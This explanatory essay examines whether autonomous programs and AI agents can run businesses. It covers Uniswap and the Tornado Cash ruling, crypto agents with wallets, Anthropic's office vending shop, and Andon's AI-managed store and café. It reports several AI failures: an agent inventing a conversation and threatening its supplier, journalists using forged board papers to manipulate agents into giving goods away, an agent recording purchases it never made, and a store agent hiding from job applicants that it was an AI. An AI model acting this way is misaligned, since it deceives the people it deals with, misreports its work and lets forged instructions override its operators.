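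People also do the work that the contracts can't. The company Uniswap Labs wrote the contracts and runs the website that many customers use to reach them. A pool cannot upgrade itself, so for each new version programmers have had to write new contracts and persuade depositors to move. The company has also handled the legal disputes. Investors who had lost money on fraudulent tokens sued Uniswap Labs and its founder, and a federal judge dismissed their case in 2023. The US securities regulator investigated the company and dropped the matter in February 2025.

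None of this appears in a pool's accounts. The automated part of the exchange passed its income on to depositors. Uniswap Labs, a company with human managers, paid for the rest and sought its profit outside the pools. It raised money from investors and, from October 2023 until the December 2025 vote, charged its own fee on many trades made through its website.

### Can anyone own an unchangeable program?

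An American appeals court took up this question in a case about sanctions on Tornado Cash, a "mixer" program on Ethereum. Users deposit equal sums in a shared pool and later withdraw them to new addresses, which makes it hard for outsiders to match a withdrawal to a deposit. The US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash in 2022 because North Korean hackers had laundered stolen money through it, and six users sued.

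The developers had given up control of the pools in 2020, in a ceremony with more than 1,100 participants. After that, nobody could alter or remove at least twenty of the contracts. In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024), Judge Don Willett wrote for the court that these contracts were not "property" that the Treasury could block. He reasoned that property must be ownable, and that an owner can keep other people out. Nobody could keep anyone out of the pools, and the North Korean hackers could still withdraw their money during the sanctions.

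The Treasury argued that its own definition of property includes contracts and services. Willett replied that a contract needs two parties and that an unchangeable program has no party behind it to make or accept an offer. He rejected the lower court's comparison of the pools to a vending machine because the owner of a vending machine can restock, move or unplug it. He also held that the pools were tools people use to provide a service, not services themselves.

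Willett wrote only about the meaning of "property" in sanctions law. He left open whether Tornado Cash was an "entity", and he did not say that the program owned itself. But his reasoning makes it hard to call such a program a business, because neither the software nor anyone else has an owner's right to keep the pools' profits or to sell or close the pools. He also did not identify any profit for an owner to keep. Some people earned fees by paying network charges on behalf of users, and some holders of a token called TORN could collect a share, but those fees came through separate contracts that people could still change.

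Bayern's company is almost the opposite of this, because a court could order it to unplug its vending machines. Making a program ownerless doesn't necessarily protect the people who wrote it. By the time of the ruling, US prosecutors had charged two of Tornado Cash's developers and Dutch authorities had arrested a third.

The decision may cover few other programs. BCLP's *Fifth Circuit Rules OFAC Cannot Sanction Tornado Cash*, a law firm's note, suggests that the reasoning would not apply where an organization keeps some control over its network. Uniswap falls in between, because nobody can change how a version 2 pool trades, but UNI holders decide where part of the fee goes. Bloomberg Law's *‘Smart Contracts’ Ruling Forces a Blockchain Development Rethink* notes that legislation on blockchain organizations can require their contracts to be open to amendment, which may bring those contracts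 back within the Treasury's reach. A founder may therefore have to choose between a program that the law recognizes as part of a company and one that nobody can own.

### Agents with wallets

Unlike Uniswap's contracts, an AI agent can look for customers and answer letters. But running a large AI model on Ethereum would cost far too much, so the model runs on ordinary servers and only the agent's money is on the blockchain.

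The agent's wallet is in essence a secret number, called a private key, and any person or program that has the key can sign payments. *The Agent Economy* (2026) proposes putting the money in a smart contract that adds spending rules, such as a minimum reserve or a fixed share of income for renting computers. To buy a service, the agent can use x402, a payment standard for websites:

1. The agent requests some data or computing from a website.
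2. The site replies with the standard web code for "Payment Required" and states its price.
3. The agent signs a permission to transfer that amount, usually in USDC.
4. A go-between called a facilitator sends the permission to the blockchain and pays the network's fee.

According to SourcePulse's *automaton by Conway-Research*, Conway Research's Automaton creates an Ethereum wallet and an access key when it starts. It then repeats a cycle of reasoning, acting through tools and checking the results. It can run programs, register web domains and pay for its own AI model. According to the project's description, "If it cannot pay, it stops existing."

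The computers these agents run on still have an owner. In an update to that description, Automaton's creator, who goes by Sigil, says he has bought more servers for Conway Cloud, the service that sells computing to the agents. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a wallet lets an agent pay without asking a person each time, but the people who administer its servers can still shut it down. Agents can also use conventional financial services through software, according to the same survey, so a blockchain is only one way to give an agent money.

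*Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) sets out a break-even test for agents of this kind:

expected revenue ≥ AI model + tools + servers + transaction fees + failed attempts

The last item matters especially for agents, because an agent that tries a job three times pays for the model three times. Unlike the poster shop's accounts, the formula has no separate entry for winning customers, taxes or human help, so an agent could pass it while relying on unpaid work.

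### What the agents have earned

Nobody seems to have published audited accounts showing that an Automaton or any similar agent has covered its own computing costs. Most of the evidence is reports written by the agents, or at least published under their names.

In Tiphis's *Surviving as an AI Agent*, an agent called Fortune Cat describes more than 230 hours on Conway Cloud. It had about $7.61 of credit left and had started 371 helper agents, all of which had stopped running. The article lists "Revenue Models That Actually Work", beginning with tips paid for technical articles, but gives no revenue figure. When its credit falls below ten cents, the agent sends distress signals, which help only if someone adds credit.

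dutchaiagency's *We started as four AI agents with $100. Now we’re two* (2026) gives more figures for another group of agents, which shared a wallet and offered code reviews for 25 USDC and small repairs for 60. They had a website, a public code repository and a social media account with three followers. They reported no paid revenue and 1 USDC of spending. One review a month would have paid for roughly three weeks of their later budget of €1 a day.

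The reported spending is also suspiciously low. Several AI models that wake every half hour should cost more than 1 USDC, so somebody was probably paying for them outside the wallet. The project had a human operator, Leon, who could message all the agents at once. The wallet's key was on a laptop, so whoever controlled the laptop could move the money. On 4 May 2026 the whole balance of 113.89 USDC went to another address, but the post still described the nearly empty wallet as the project's official one.

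An agent called sami received $600 in March 2026. *Week 1* (sami openlife, 2026) reports that the agent produced 32 articles and three small products, earned nothing and had $499 left, which would have lasted about five more weeks at $101 a week. The agent had spent most of its early budget waking every five minutes to look for work. After GitHub, the site where programmers share code, banned its account, people set up a replacement service and gave sami a server.

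Enterprise DNA's *The abandoned agent that's still alive and self-employed, five months later* reported that sami was still running and that five other agents in the same experiment had run out of money. According to the article, sami funded itself by looking for paid coding tasks on GitHub, bidding for work on marketplaces for agents and writing books to sell online. The article gives no figures for sami's income or computing costs, and it relies on a single thread on X. It also claims that the researchers gave the agents no instructions or supervision, but the agent's own account mentions a human collaborator who helped rewrite sami's instructions and recruited it to a company.

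Blockchain records offer a broader check. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) counts 136.7 million x402 payments worth $44.1 million over 280 days to June 2026 on Base, a low-cost network linked to Ethereum. It then traces where the wallets got their money to see whether each payment reached anyone outside the payer's own group.

About 21% of the payments, making up 54% of the value, went from a wallet back to itself or around a closed loop. Another 64% of payments stayed within groups of linked wallets. Some of these may be legitimate, since a company that funds wallets for many customers leaves the same pattern. At most $20.3 million went to independent sellers, and only $187,861 could be traced to an identifiable service. Of the 811 recipients in the main catalogue of services, 624 had received a payment, and half of those had earned less than $4.

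The study doesn't show how many of the sellers were AI agents. Even if agents ran every service behind the $187,861, they would have earned about $671 a day in total, before costs. The payment system can carry millions of small payments, but that is little evidence of how many customers an agent will find.

### Service revenue and token gains

Some agents with wallets have become rich on paper without selling any service. The most famous is Terminal of Truths, whose wallet held a token called GOAT. According to *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (2025), the agent promoted the token and raised its value to more than $1 million. Buyers of such a token are often paying for the story of an AI with its own money and hoping to resell the token for more.

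An agent can earn service revenue every month if customers keep finding the service useful. Selling its own token is more like raising money from investors. Suppose that in one month an agent earns $40 from code reviews, spends $300 on computing and sells $2,000 worth of its token. Its balance rises by $1,740, but the business has lost $260. If the losses continue, the agent will eventually have to sell more tokens to keep running.

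An agent's gains on a token it hasn't sold may be smaller than they look. Suppose a Uniswap pool holds 1 million tokens and $50,000, so the price is five cents. An agent that holds another 20 million tokens appears to have $1 million. Uniswap's pricing rule keeps the product of the two amounts in the pool constant, so if the agent sells all its tokens to the pool, the pool will hold 21 million tokens and about $2,400. The agent receives less than $48,000. It can't collect more than the $50,000 that was in the pool unless new buyers arrive.

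*Paper Agents, Paper Gains* (Yu, Zhao and Sui, 2026) compared the treasuries of 11 trading agents with the returns of 925,323 holders of their tokens. The treasuries had paper gains of more than $30 million, while the holders had lost $191.7 million and the tokens had fallen an average of 93% from their peaks. The paper's wider survey included an agent called AIXBT, which had 421,080 token holders but managed only $3,393, less than a cent per holder. Two of the three researchers work at Pantera Capital, which invests in digital currencies, so hostility to the industry is unlikely to explain the results.

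Yu and colleagues also found that most "trading agents" did not trade by themselves. Only three of the ten projects they surveyed actively traded with pooled money. Four had public wallets, but the researchers could not confirm that software had made any of these wallets' trades without a person, because the blockchain records transactions but not who ordered them. The team behind one of the main agent frameworks told them that large language models (LLMs), which these agents use, "cannot trade well" without human insight.

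That difficulty applies to a 2026 post on X by supporters of a token called TIBBIR, which Sci-Tech Today repeats. The post claimed that an AI agent had set up a company on a blockchain with its own treasury, revenue rules and identity token, and that no person was involved in funding or running it. The article gives no revenue figures, customers or audit, and its writer does not argue that the company will be profitable. A revenue rule in a smart contract determines where money goes after a customer pays, so it can exist without any customers. Testing the claim would require the wallet's address, records of payments from customers unconnected to the project, and the bills for the AI model, including who paid them. Until somebody publishes those, the post is best read as promotion for a token whose holders gain if the story attracts buyers.

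## The AI-run shop in Anthropic's offices

The agents with wallets had to find their own customers, and most found hardly any. In March 2025 the AI developer Anthropic began an experiment that avoided this difficulty. Its AI model, Claude, ran a small shop in the lunchroom of Anthropic's San Francisco office, where employees would see it every day. Anthropic's partner was Andon Labs, which tests AI systems for safety and later opened Luna's shop. Andon adapted the code for the shop from Vending-Bench, its simulation of a vending machine business, in about three days.

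### A fridge and a set of instructions

The shop was a small fridge with baskets on top and an iPad for self-checkout. The agent, which staff called Claudius, was a copy of Claude Sonnet 3.7. Anthropic's *Project Vend* prints part of the agent's instructions, which described it as the owner of a vending machine. They told it to make a profit by stocking popular products from wholesalers, and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. Claudius was an owner in name only, since Anthropic and Andon kept control of the shop.

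Claudius chose the products, set the prices, decided when to reorder and answered customers. It could search the web, change prices on the iPad and talk to employees on Slack, an office chat service. Its emails went only to Andon. Claudius also kept notes on things like its cash balance, because the shop's full history was too long for the model to process at once.

Andon's staff did the physical work. Claudius's instructions set an hourly fee for restocking and inspecting the machine, while questions were free. Andon also acted as the wholesaler without telling Claudius. Lewis-Kraus reports in *What Is Claude?* that messages to suppliers went to Andon's staff first, so a person was always between the agent and anyone selling real goods.

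### The first month's losses

Claudius started with $1,000 and had just under $800 about a month later, according to Euronews (2025). Anthropic's chart of the decline covers 13 March to 17 April, according to The Decoder.

Much of the shop's loss came from cubes of tungsten, a very dense metal. One employee asked for a cube as a joke, and others made the same request. Claudius quoted prices without looking up what the cubes cost, bought a large number and sold them at a loss. Lewis-Kraus writes that on one day in April the cubes cut the shop's net worth by 17%. If the shop was still worth nearly $1,000, that was about $170, or most of what it lost that month.

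Customers also talked Claudius into discounts. Some invented discount codes, and one employee got 100% off. Claudius gave other things away, including a bag of chips and a tungsten cube, and offered 25% off to Anthropic employees, who were nearly all of its customers. A 25% discount loses money unless the list price is at least a third above cost. A drink that costs the shop $2.40 and normally sells for $3 would bring in $2.25, a loss of 15 cents. When an employee questioned the policy, Claudius agreed and announced that it would drop discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

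Anthropic suspected that it had caused this weakness by training Claude to be a helpful assistant. Such a model tends to grant customers' requests, but a shopkeeper has to consider whether doing so is profitable. Andon's co-founder Lukas Petersson makes the same point in Latent Space's *Reality*, a 2026 podcast interview. He had wanted Claudius to wait until perhaps five more people asked for a product before stocking it, but it did what each person asked.

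Some of Claudius's failures look more like the result of poor memory and missing tools, which Anthropic also blamed, than of too much helpfulness. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, Claudius said only that it would keep the request in mind. An agent too eager to please would surely have ordered them. Claudius also kept charging $3 for Coke Zero next to a staff fridge where the same drink was free, and for a time it told customers to pay into an account that did not exist.

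On 31 March, Claudius described a conversation about restocking with "Sarah" at Andon. When an Andon employee pointed out that no such person worked there, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service and claimed to have signed its contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the Simpsons' address in the cartoon. The next morning it told customers that it would deliver their orders wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Employees objected that a language model can't wear clothes, and Claudius sent many emails to Anthropic's security team. It then wrote a note about an imaginary meeting at which security explained the episode as an April Fools' joke. After that, Claudius went back to normal.

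Anthropic does not know what caused this. The episode matters commercially because a conversation that never took place led Claudius to threaten to stop using the only firm that stocked its shelves.

Claudius did some parts of the job well. It found suppliers of unusual goods, set up a pre-order service when an employee suggested it, and refused requests for dangerous items. Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claudius but that better tools and instructions could probably fix most of its faults.

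### Better tools and two more agents

The second report, Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), appeared that December. Newer models now ran the shop, first Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic and Andon had also made these changes:

| Change | What it does | Weakness it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Customer database | Keeps track of customers, suppliers, orders and deliveries | Poor memory of past dealings |
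| Visible purchase costs | Shows what the shop paid for each item in stock | Selling below cost |
| Web browser | Checks prices and delivery details on suppliers' sites | Quoting without research |
| Payment links | Collect the money before the shop places an order | Customers who don't pay |
| CEO agent, "Seymour Cash" | Sets targets and rules on financial requests | Discounts and free items |
| Merchandise agent, "Clothius" | Designs and orders T-shirts, hats and other custom goods | One agent doing every job |

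Andon also split Claudius into several copies that shared some memory. Andon's other co-founder, Axel Backlund, told Latent Space that a single agent gave poor service when it had to jump between ten conversations.

Weeks with a loss largely disappeared, and the business grew to two machines in San Francisco, one in New York and one in London. After the CEO agent was added, the number of discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items by half.

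It is hard to tell which change caused the improvement, because Anthropic kept altering the set-up and had no unchanged shop for comparison. Firmer instructions also reduced the discounts, as did employees' growing boredom with haggling.

Clothius was one of the clearer successes. Many of its products earned a decent profit, and the most popular was a stress ball with Anthropic's name on it. Clothius even made money on some tungsten cubes, and this became much easier after Andon bought a laser machine to engrave them in-house. It is unclear whether the shop's accounts include the price of that machine.

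### Why a checklist worked better than a boss

Anthropic introduced Seymour Cash, an agent in charge of the shop's finances, to put pressure on Claudius. Seymour Cash set goals, such as selling 100 items in a week, and Claudius had to report back. In one message, Seymour Cash praised a day's revenue of $408.75, about twice the target, and banned prices with a margin under 50%. In the same message, it wrote that the quarter's revenue was $2,649.20 against a goal of $15,000, leaving $12,287.25 to earn. The correct remainder is $12,350.80.

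Seymour was also less strict than it sounded. It refused more than 100 of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently but approved about eight times as many. Discounts fell, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. A refund on a $10 item costs the shop the full $10, compared with $2 for a 20% discount. Anthropic thought the shop might have started making money despite having Seymour as CEO.

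According to Backlund, Claudius would explain that a customer was in a difficult situation, and Seymour would agree to an exception. The two agents ran on the same model and had many of the same blind spots. Some nights they exchanged messages until morning, drifting from sales targets to "eternal transcendence" and adding to the computing costs. Petersson guesses that when the agents talk only to each other for hours, they fall back into the habits of a helpful assistant.

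Anthropic judged that a simple procedure helped more. When a customer asked for a new product, Claudius had to research the price and delivery time before quoting either. Its quoted prices and delivery times went up, but both became realistic. Anthropic compares this to the checklists ordinary companies use to help staff avoid mistakes that others have already made.

The check probably helped because it brings in a fact from outside the conversation. A customer can argue with Claudius about fairness, and Claudius can pass the argument on to Seymour, but arguing won't lower a supplier's price from $50 to $30. The evidence is limited, since Anthropic gives no separate figure for what the procedure achieved. Still, one of the most useful additions to an AI shopkeeper was a fixed rule, and fixed rules were all that Maxwell's StorJ had to work with.

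### Onions, a security guard and an election

In phase two, the shop also made mistakes that no price check would catch. An engineer asked to fix in advance the price of a large quantity of onions for January. Seymour proposed 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, the middle of the range of suppliers' quotes. The engineer would buy the onions elsewhere in January, and one side would pay the other the difference between the market price and $0.65 a pound. If the market price rose to $0.80, the shop would owe the engineer $60, and if it fell to $0.50, the engineer would owe the shop $60. The shop charged nothing for taking this risk, so on its own estimate it could expect to earn nothing.

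The deal was also illegal under the Onion Futures Act of 1958, which bans such contracts. Seymour cancelled it after another employee pointed this out. The law may well have been in the model's training data, but neither agent looked for legal problems before the employee raised one.

When an employee reported shoplifting, Claudius first suggested messaging the thieves to demand payment, though nobody knew who they were. It then offered the employee a job as a security guard at $10 an hour, which was well below California's minimum wage. Claudius had no authority to hire anyone, but if it had really controlled the company, the company might have faced a wage claim.

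The election was meant to choose a name for the new CEO agent, but it came to affect who could give the agents orders. Claudius, which ran the vote, accepted claims about other people's votes without evidence. Petersson recalls one man persuading Claudius that every Apple employee backed his suggestion, which gave that name 164,000 votes. An employee called Mihir then won, and Claudius announced that Mihir was the chief executive. Petersson says Mihir resigned the next day, while Anthropic says the people overseeing the project had to take back control.

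This was funny in an office, but in the kind of company Bayern describes, someone who persuaded the software to appoint them might gain control of the company's money. With no human in charge, nobody could reverse the appointment.

### Three weeks in a newsroom

By late 2025 Anthropic's employees had lost interest in tricking Claudius, so the company offered the shop to the *Wall Street Journal*. Its reporter Joanna Stern took it on and described the trial in an article that To Vima republished. Claudius had a budget of $1,000. At first a person had to approve its orders, but later it could make purchases of up to $80 each on its own, according to a Hebrew version of the story, Globes' *זה מה שקרה כשסוכן AI מונה לנהל את מכונת החטיפים במשרד*.

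In the first week, Claudius used the older design and ran on Sonnet 3.7. It followed its rules while only a few people could message it, but then nearly 70 journalists joined the chat. After more than 140 messages, one journalist convinced Claudius that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and it announced a day of free goods. Another cited a made-up company rule and told it to stop charging, and it set every price to zero. It also approved the purchase of a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and gave them all away.

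The shop was soon more than $1,000 in the red, even though the newspaper returned the PlayStation. A games console costs several times the $80 limit, so a person presumably approved the order, but human approval protects a business only if the person giving it wants the business to make money.

For the second attempt, Anthropic brought in Sonnet 4.5 and Seymour Cash. Seymour ended the giveaway, and for a while Claudius turned down requests for price cuts. Then the reporter behind the Soviet story produced forged company papers. One gave the purpose of the business as bringing "fun, joy and excitement" to the newsroom, and another recorded a board vote suspending Seymour's powers and all sales for profit. After discussing the vote with Claudius, Seymour accepted it, and everything was free again.

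Anthropic and Andon suggested that the long conversations had crowded out the original instructions. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team behind the project, added that this version of the model had fewer safeguards than the one customers use. Both explanations could be true, but the second set-up also failed because it had no way to check whether a document was real. A second agent did not help because it read the same forgery.

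The trial is an unfair forecast of profits because few shops have 70 customers working together to ruin them. But anyone can message an online business, and anyone who finds a trick that works can post it for others to copy.

### What has changed since

Anthropic does not appear to have published a third phase, but the shops kept running and Andon has described later versions. By the time of the founders' Latent Space interview, the agents were using a newer Sonnet model. Seymour handled new projects, such as a mystery box, while Claudius handled daily requests. Claudius had become less likely to quote prices that were too low, so Backlund thought it needed a strict boss less. The agents could also buy from Amazon themselves. Once, Seymour told Claudius not to make a purchase, but Claudius was already checking out and saw the message too late.

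In June 2026 Petersson said he didn't think humans could do much better than the office machine. Lichtenberg's *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (2026) quotes him without any sales or profit figures. Andon has a commercial interest in the claim. That September the company announced that it was opening up its platform, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

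Lichtenberg also reports a test that gives mixed support. About 25 journalists at *Fortune* asked an Andon agent called Vendo to buy supplies for a conference. One of them forged a letter on hotel notepaper that named senior colleagues, and Vendo rejected it. Vendo did better than Seymour here, but it faced one forgery rather than a week of pressure from a whole newsroom. When dozens of requests arrived together, Vendo lost track of several orders and recorded items as bought when they weren't. It ordered everything in a rush the night before, and the goods arrived just in time.

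### How much the profit figure covers

Anthropic reports profit for all the machines together and does not say whether the figure accounts for the cost of labour or computing. The first set of instructions included an hourly fee for physical work but no charge for the AI model, which belonged to Anthropic. In phase two, Andon's staff and Anthropic employees stocked the shelves, other employees gave advice on sales, and people had to help the agents out of awkward dealings with customers.

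The cost of human help could wipe out the shop's profit even if it met Seymour's own targets. Revenue of $15,000 in a quarter at a 50% margin leaves $7,500 after paying for the goods. At $30 an hour, that would cover 250 hours of human help, or about 19 hours a week. If each of the four machines needed an hour of attention every working day, the total would be 20 hours a week, and the shop would lose money before paying for computing or for the engineers who kept improving it. Petersson could therefore be right that a human would do no better, because a person might not be able to earn a living from these fridges either.

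The shop had advantages that few businesses have. It spent nothing on finding customers, and Anthropic gave it the space. Petersson thought a machine in a public place would probably be vandalised. Some employees bought things for fun, and one complained on Slack of having spent $15 on 120 grams of sweets, according to CBS News' *Why Anthropic's AI Claude tried to contact the FBI in a test*. Anthropic also allows almost no branded merchandise, as Lewis-Kraus notes, which may help explain the demand for Clothius's stress balls.

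The same customers also cost the shop money. One tricked Claudius out of $200 by claiming that it had already promised a discount. A shop that didn't negotiate, like an ordinary vending machine, might lose less to tricks, but it would probably sell less too.

Human checks on purchases make the result even harder to interpret. In phase two, Anthropic gave Claudius no means of paying, so that it would have to ask a person before buying anything. A reviewer who can refuse an order for 50 tungsten cubes that have no buyers can prevent the kind of loss that did the most harm in phase one. The shop was therefore not fully autonomous by the definition used here, and its profit was partly due to the reviewers. Measuring their contribution would require knowing how many orders they refused and what those orders would have cost, but neither of Anthropic's reports gives those numbers. Financial accounts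 from the period since the agents began buying from Amazon themselves would be a better test, but Andon does not seem to have released any.

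## A store and a café with an AI manager and human staff

In spring 2026 Andon Labs opened a gift shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm and put an AI agent in charge of each. Neither business had the advantages of Anthropic's office shops, which paid no rent and sold to people who worked nearby. Both agents hired people for physical tasks such as unlocking the door and making coffee, so the two businesses also provide some evidence of how AI models manage employees.

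### A shop on Union Street

Andon's founders signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month for a shop in Cow Hollow, which has plenty of foot traffic. They gave the agent, Luna, $100,000, a company bank card and internet access, and told it to open a store and make a profit. Luna runs on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, according to *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026). It watches the shop through security cameras, deals with suppliers by phone and email, and sends the staff instructions on Slack.

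Luna did most of the work of opening the shop, Andon Market. It designed the brand, chose the stock, and set the prices and opening hours. It found painters on Yelp, told them over the phone what to do, paid them and left a review, according to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, a Ukrainian summary of Bloomberg's reporting. A contractor built the furniture and shelves. Luna advertised the jobs, interviewed applicants by phone and hired two people. It also applied for a loan.

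Luna's choice of stock has impressed visitors less. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) compares the shop to a boutique with "mediocre home decor". The shop sells candles, books, board games and art prints that Luna designed. Luna ordered too many kinds of scented candle. NDTV's *Meet Luna, An AI Bot Running Boutique Store With 2 Human Employees* reports that Luna also bought 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and then listed them as merchandise.

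Luna described a better idea in *On Running a Real Business*, a post it wrote 13 days in. It had arranged to sell goods on consignment, which means the shop pays the supplier only after an item sells. This lets a shop with little money fill its shelves without risking that money on stock.

Luna also handles the sales. Slashdot quotes an SFGate reporter who wanted a can of Olipop, a soft drink, and had to order it from Luna through a telephone handset while the clerk stood at the counter. Luna confused the name with "lollipop" and replied that the shop did not sell lollipops. Once this was cleared up, Luna entered the sale and the reporter tapped a card. A self-checkout like the one on Claudius's fridge needs no AI model and would have been quicker.

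Andon signed the lease for Andon Market, put up the money, and can replace the AI agent, Luna, whenever it likes, so Andon owns the shop. The shop's website, however, calls it "AI-owned" and gives Luna's title as "Owner".

### What $500 a day would pay for

By late April the shop had lost about $13,000, according to bzh.life and NDTV. Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store* says instead that Luna had "spent" about $13,000, and money spent on stock is lost only if the stock doesn't sell. By August the loss had reached about $62,000.

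Luna calculated that the shop had to earn about $500 a day to break even. bzh.life does not say whether this means $500 of sales or $500 left over after paying for the goods, and the difference is large. The shop is open 56 hours a week, according to its website. Suppose one clerk is on duty at a time and costs $30 an hour, the rate used for human help in the earlier examples.

| Daily cost | Amount |
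|---|---|
| Rent: $7,500 a month | $250 |
| One clerk: 56 hours a week at $30 | $240 |
| Total before goods and computing | $490 |

If Luna's $500 figure refers to sales, and the goods cost half their retail price, the shop keeps $250, which pays the rent but leaves nothing for the clerk. If it refers to what remains after paying for the goods, the money covers the rent and the clerk, with $10 left for electricity, computing and everything else. The shop would then have to sell $1,000 worth of goods a day. At $20 a purchase, that is 50 purchases, or about six an hour.

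The shop seems to be far from that. When the magazine *IEEE Spectrum* spoke to a clerk named Felix about an hour into his shift, two people had come in. Both took free pins and stickers, but neither bought anything, according to the passage that Slashdot quotes.

Four months' rent comes to $30,000, or 48% of the $62,000 loss. On the assumptions in the table, one clerk costs another $29,000 over the same period. If both bills came out of Luna's money, they account for $59,000 of the loss, and the shop's sales fell about $3,000 short of covering its stock, fittings and computing. The shortfall may be larger, because SFGate reported that revenue lagged far behind the cost of the AI model alone. That suggests that Andon pays some of the bills separately or that the clerks cost less than $30 an hour.

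The most recent balance is hard to reconcile with the earlier figure. In September, SFGate reported that Luna's $100,000 was "now down to $60,000". If the loss was only $40,000, the shop must have made $22,000 in about a month with hardly any customers. More likely, the reporter confused the money lost with the money left, or the two figures count different things, such as cash in one case and all the shop's costs in the other.

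Based on the August figure, Luna had $38,000 left. The loss had grown by $49,000 since April, or about $12,000 a month, and at that rate the money would run out in November. The lease runs much longer. Three years' rent comes to $270,000, and Luna's whole budget would have covered only 13 months of it. Unless the shop became profitable quickly, Andon would have to put in more money.

Luna forecast a profit within three months. The founders thought this unlikely, but they expected AI models to improve and planned to give the shop better ones, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. A better model might choose more appealing stock, but it would not lower the rent, and a human manager might also have failed to sell $1,000 worth of gifts a day there.

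An AI manager may not save much in a business this small either. The owner of a small gift shop usually works the till and orders stock between customers, so the shop pays one person for both jobs. Andon Market pays for a clerk and an AI model. Felix told *IEEE Spectrum* that it was almost as if he ran the store and the AI had a checklist. Replacing a full-time manager could save more, since one paid $30 an hour costs about $5,200 a month, enough to pay for a lot of computing.

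### A lenient manager

Luna approved every request for time off and excused 27 late arrivals. It also posted an employee's salary publicly. One employee said she had to "boss the boss".

Luna often failed to schedule enough staff. NDTV reports that the shop closed for three days because Luna had not scheduled anyone to work. Those days cost $750 in rent alone. Luna also scheduled too few people for the busy weekend hours at first, but changed this after talking to the staff.

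Felix called Luna a "decent manager" and praised its flexibility about time off. He was less impressed by its instructions, and much of the shop depends on clerks judging which ones to follow. Luna repeatedly mistook an electrical cover in the floor for a loose coaster and asked him to pick it up. He also sometimes ignored requests to check something in the back because he didn't want to leave the sales floor unattended.

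The lateness ended in a dismissal, which Andon announced in August. One worker had come in late for 17 of 23 shifts. SFGate adds that the worker also left the shop during shifts and charged snacks to its credit card. Headlines said that an AI had fired a human for the first time. Stan's account of what happened is less dramatic:

1. Luna wrote an attendance policy, then forgot that it existed.
2. For months it gave the worker warnings and arranged extra training, but did nothing more.
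3. Andon stepped in and asked Luna to search its memory for the policy and consider whether the worker was still a good fit.
4. Luna recommended dismissal.
5. People at Andon reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

Petersson, Andon's co-founder, said that a human boss would probably have fired the worker much sooner. He took this to mean that AI managers would not necessarily be more ruthless than human ones. That is a fair point, but Luna's leniency had at least two causes. It forgot its own rule, and it tended to give in to people, much as Claudius did when customers asked for discounts. The first problem is easy to fix, since a simple scheduling program can flag a third late arrival. The second would remain, because Luna could still excuse every late arrival the program flagged.

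It is also hard to tell how Luna would perform without Andon's support. Andon legally employs the staff and guarantees their pay. According to Fortune (2026), Andon wrote in its launch post that nobody's livelihood depends on an AI's judgement alone, at least "for now". If Luna cancels a shift, people at Andon handle the wages. An employee who knows this can disagree with Luna at little risk, and Luna has never had to choose between paying its staff and paying the rent.

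Luna did not always tell job applicants that it was an AI. daily.dev's *We gave an AI a 3 year retail lease in SF* says that it kept quiet when it judged that the truth would hurt its chances of hiring. Luna admitted to one applicant that it had no face after the applicant apologised for not being able to see it.

Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose in the shop except to market Andon, and admits that reporting on the dismissal contributes to that marketing. If he is right, the shop's losses are partly advertising spending, and Andon has less reason to close it than an ordinary owner would. That the shop stays open is therefore weak evidence that the business is viable.

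### Opening a café in Stockholm

Andon's second agent, Mona, ran on Google's Gemini when its café opened. Business Today's *No human here, AI is the boss! Inside Stockholm’s unusual cafe* (2026) gives the opening date as 18 April 2026. Andon told Mona to run the café profitably, be friendly, work out the details for itself and ask for new tools if it needed them.

Mona handled the paperwork well. When Andon sent Mona the lease, it listed tasks in order of urgency, including registering as a food business, getting the landlord's approval and paying a $13,000 deposit on time. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* takes these details from Andon's own post. Daily Sabah and others report that Mona also arranged electricity and internet contracts, opened accounts with bread and pastry wholesalers, and obtained permits for food handling and outdoor seating.

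The police sent back the sketch Mona submitted for the seating permit, so getting the permit took more than one attempt. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, mentions this and the emails marked "EMERGENCY" that Mona sent to suppliers, and objects that the experiment burdens outsiders. A police officer who checks a bad drawing and a wholesaler who reads an urgent email about a mistaken order both do unpaid work for the café that doesn't appear in its accounts.

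Mona was more open than Luna about an AI doing the hiring, and stated it in the first line of its job advertisement. The advertisement appeared on 1 April, and Kajetan Grzelczak, a barista, at first thought it was a joke. About 30 people applied, some with doctorates. Mona passed over the applicants with doctorates and, after an interview, hired Grzelczak, who had four years' experience making coffee.

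Grzelczak said Mona was a surprisingly good boss in Dagens PS's *Stockholms-fiket som drivs av AI-Mona*. He said it communicated well and that he could say what he thought and add his own items to the menu. He also complained that it sent messages late at night and did not always handle leave properly, according to Newsbeast's *Καφετέρια στη Στοκχόλμη λειτουργεί με μάνατζερ την… τεχνητή νοημοσύνη*, a Greek version of a report by the news agency AFP.

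Mona was worst at ordering. It bought 120 eggs for a café without a stove, and when the staff pointed this out, it suggested cooking them in the high-speed oven, where they would probably have exploded. Fresh tomatoes kept going off, so it ordered 22.5 kilograms of tinned ones for the sandwiches. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Mona also bought 3,000 rubber gloves and 6,000 napkins. The baristas put the strangest purchases on a shelf where customers could see them.

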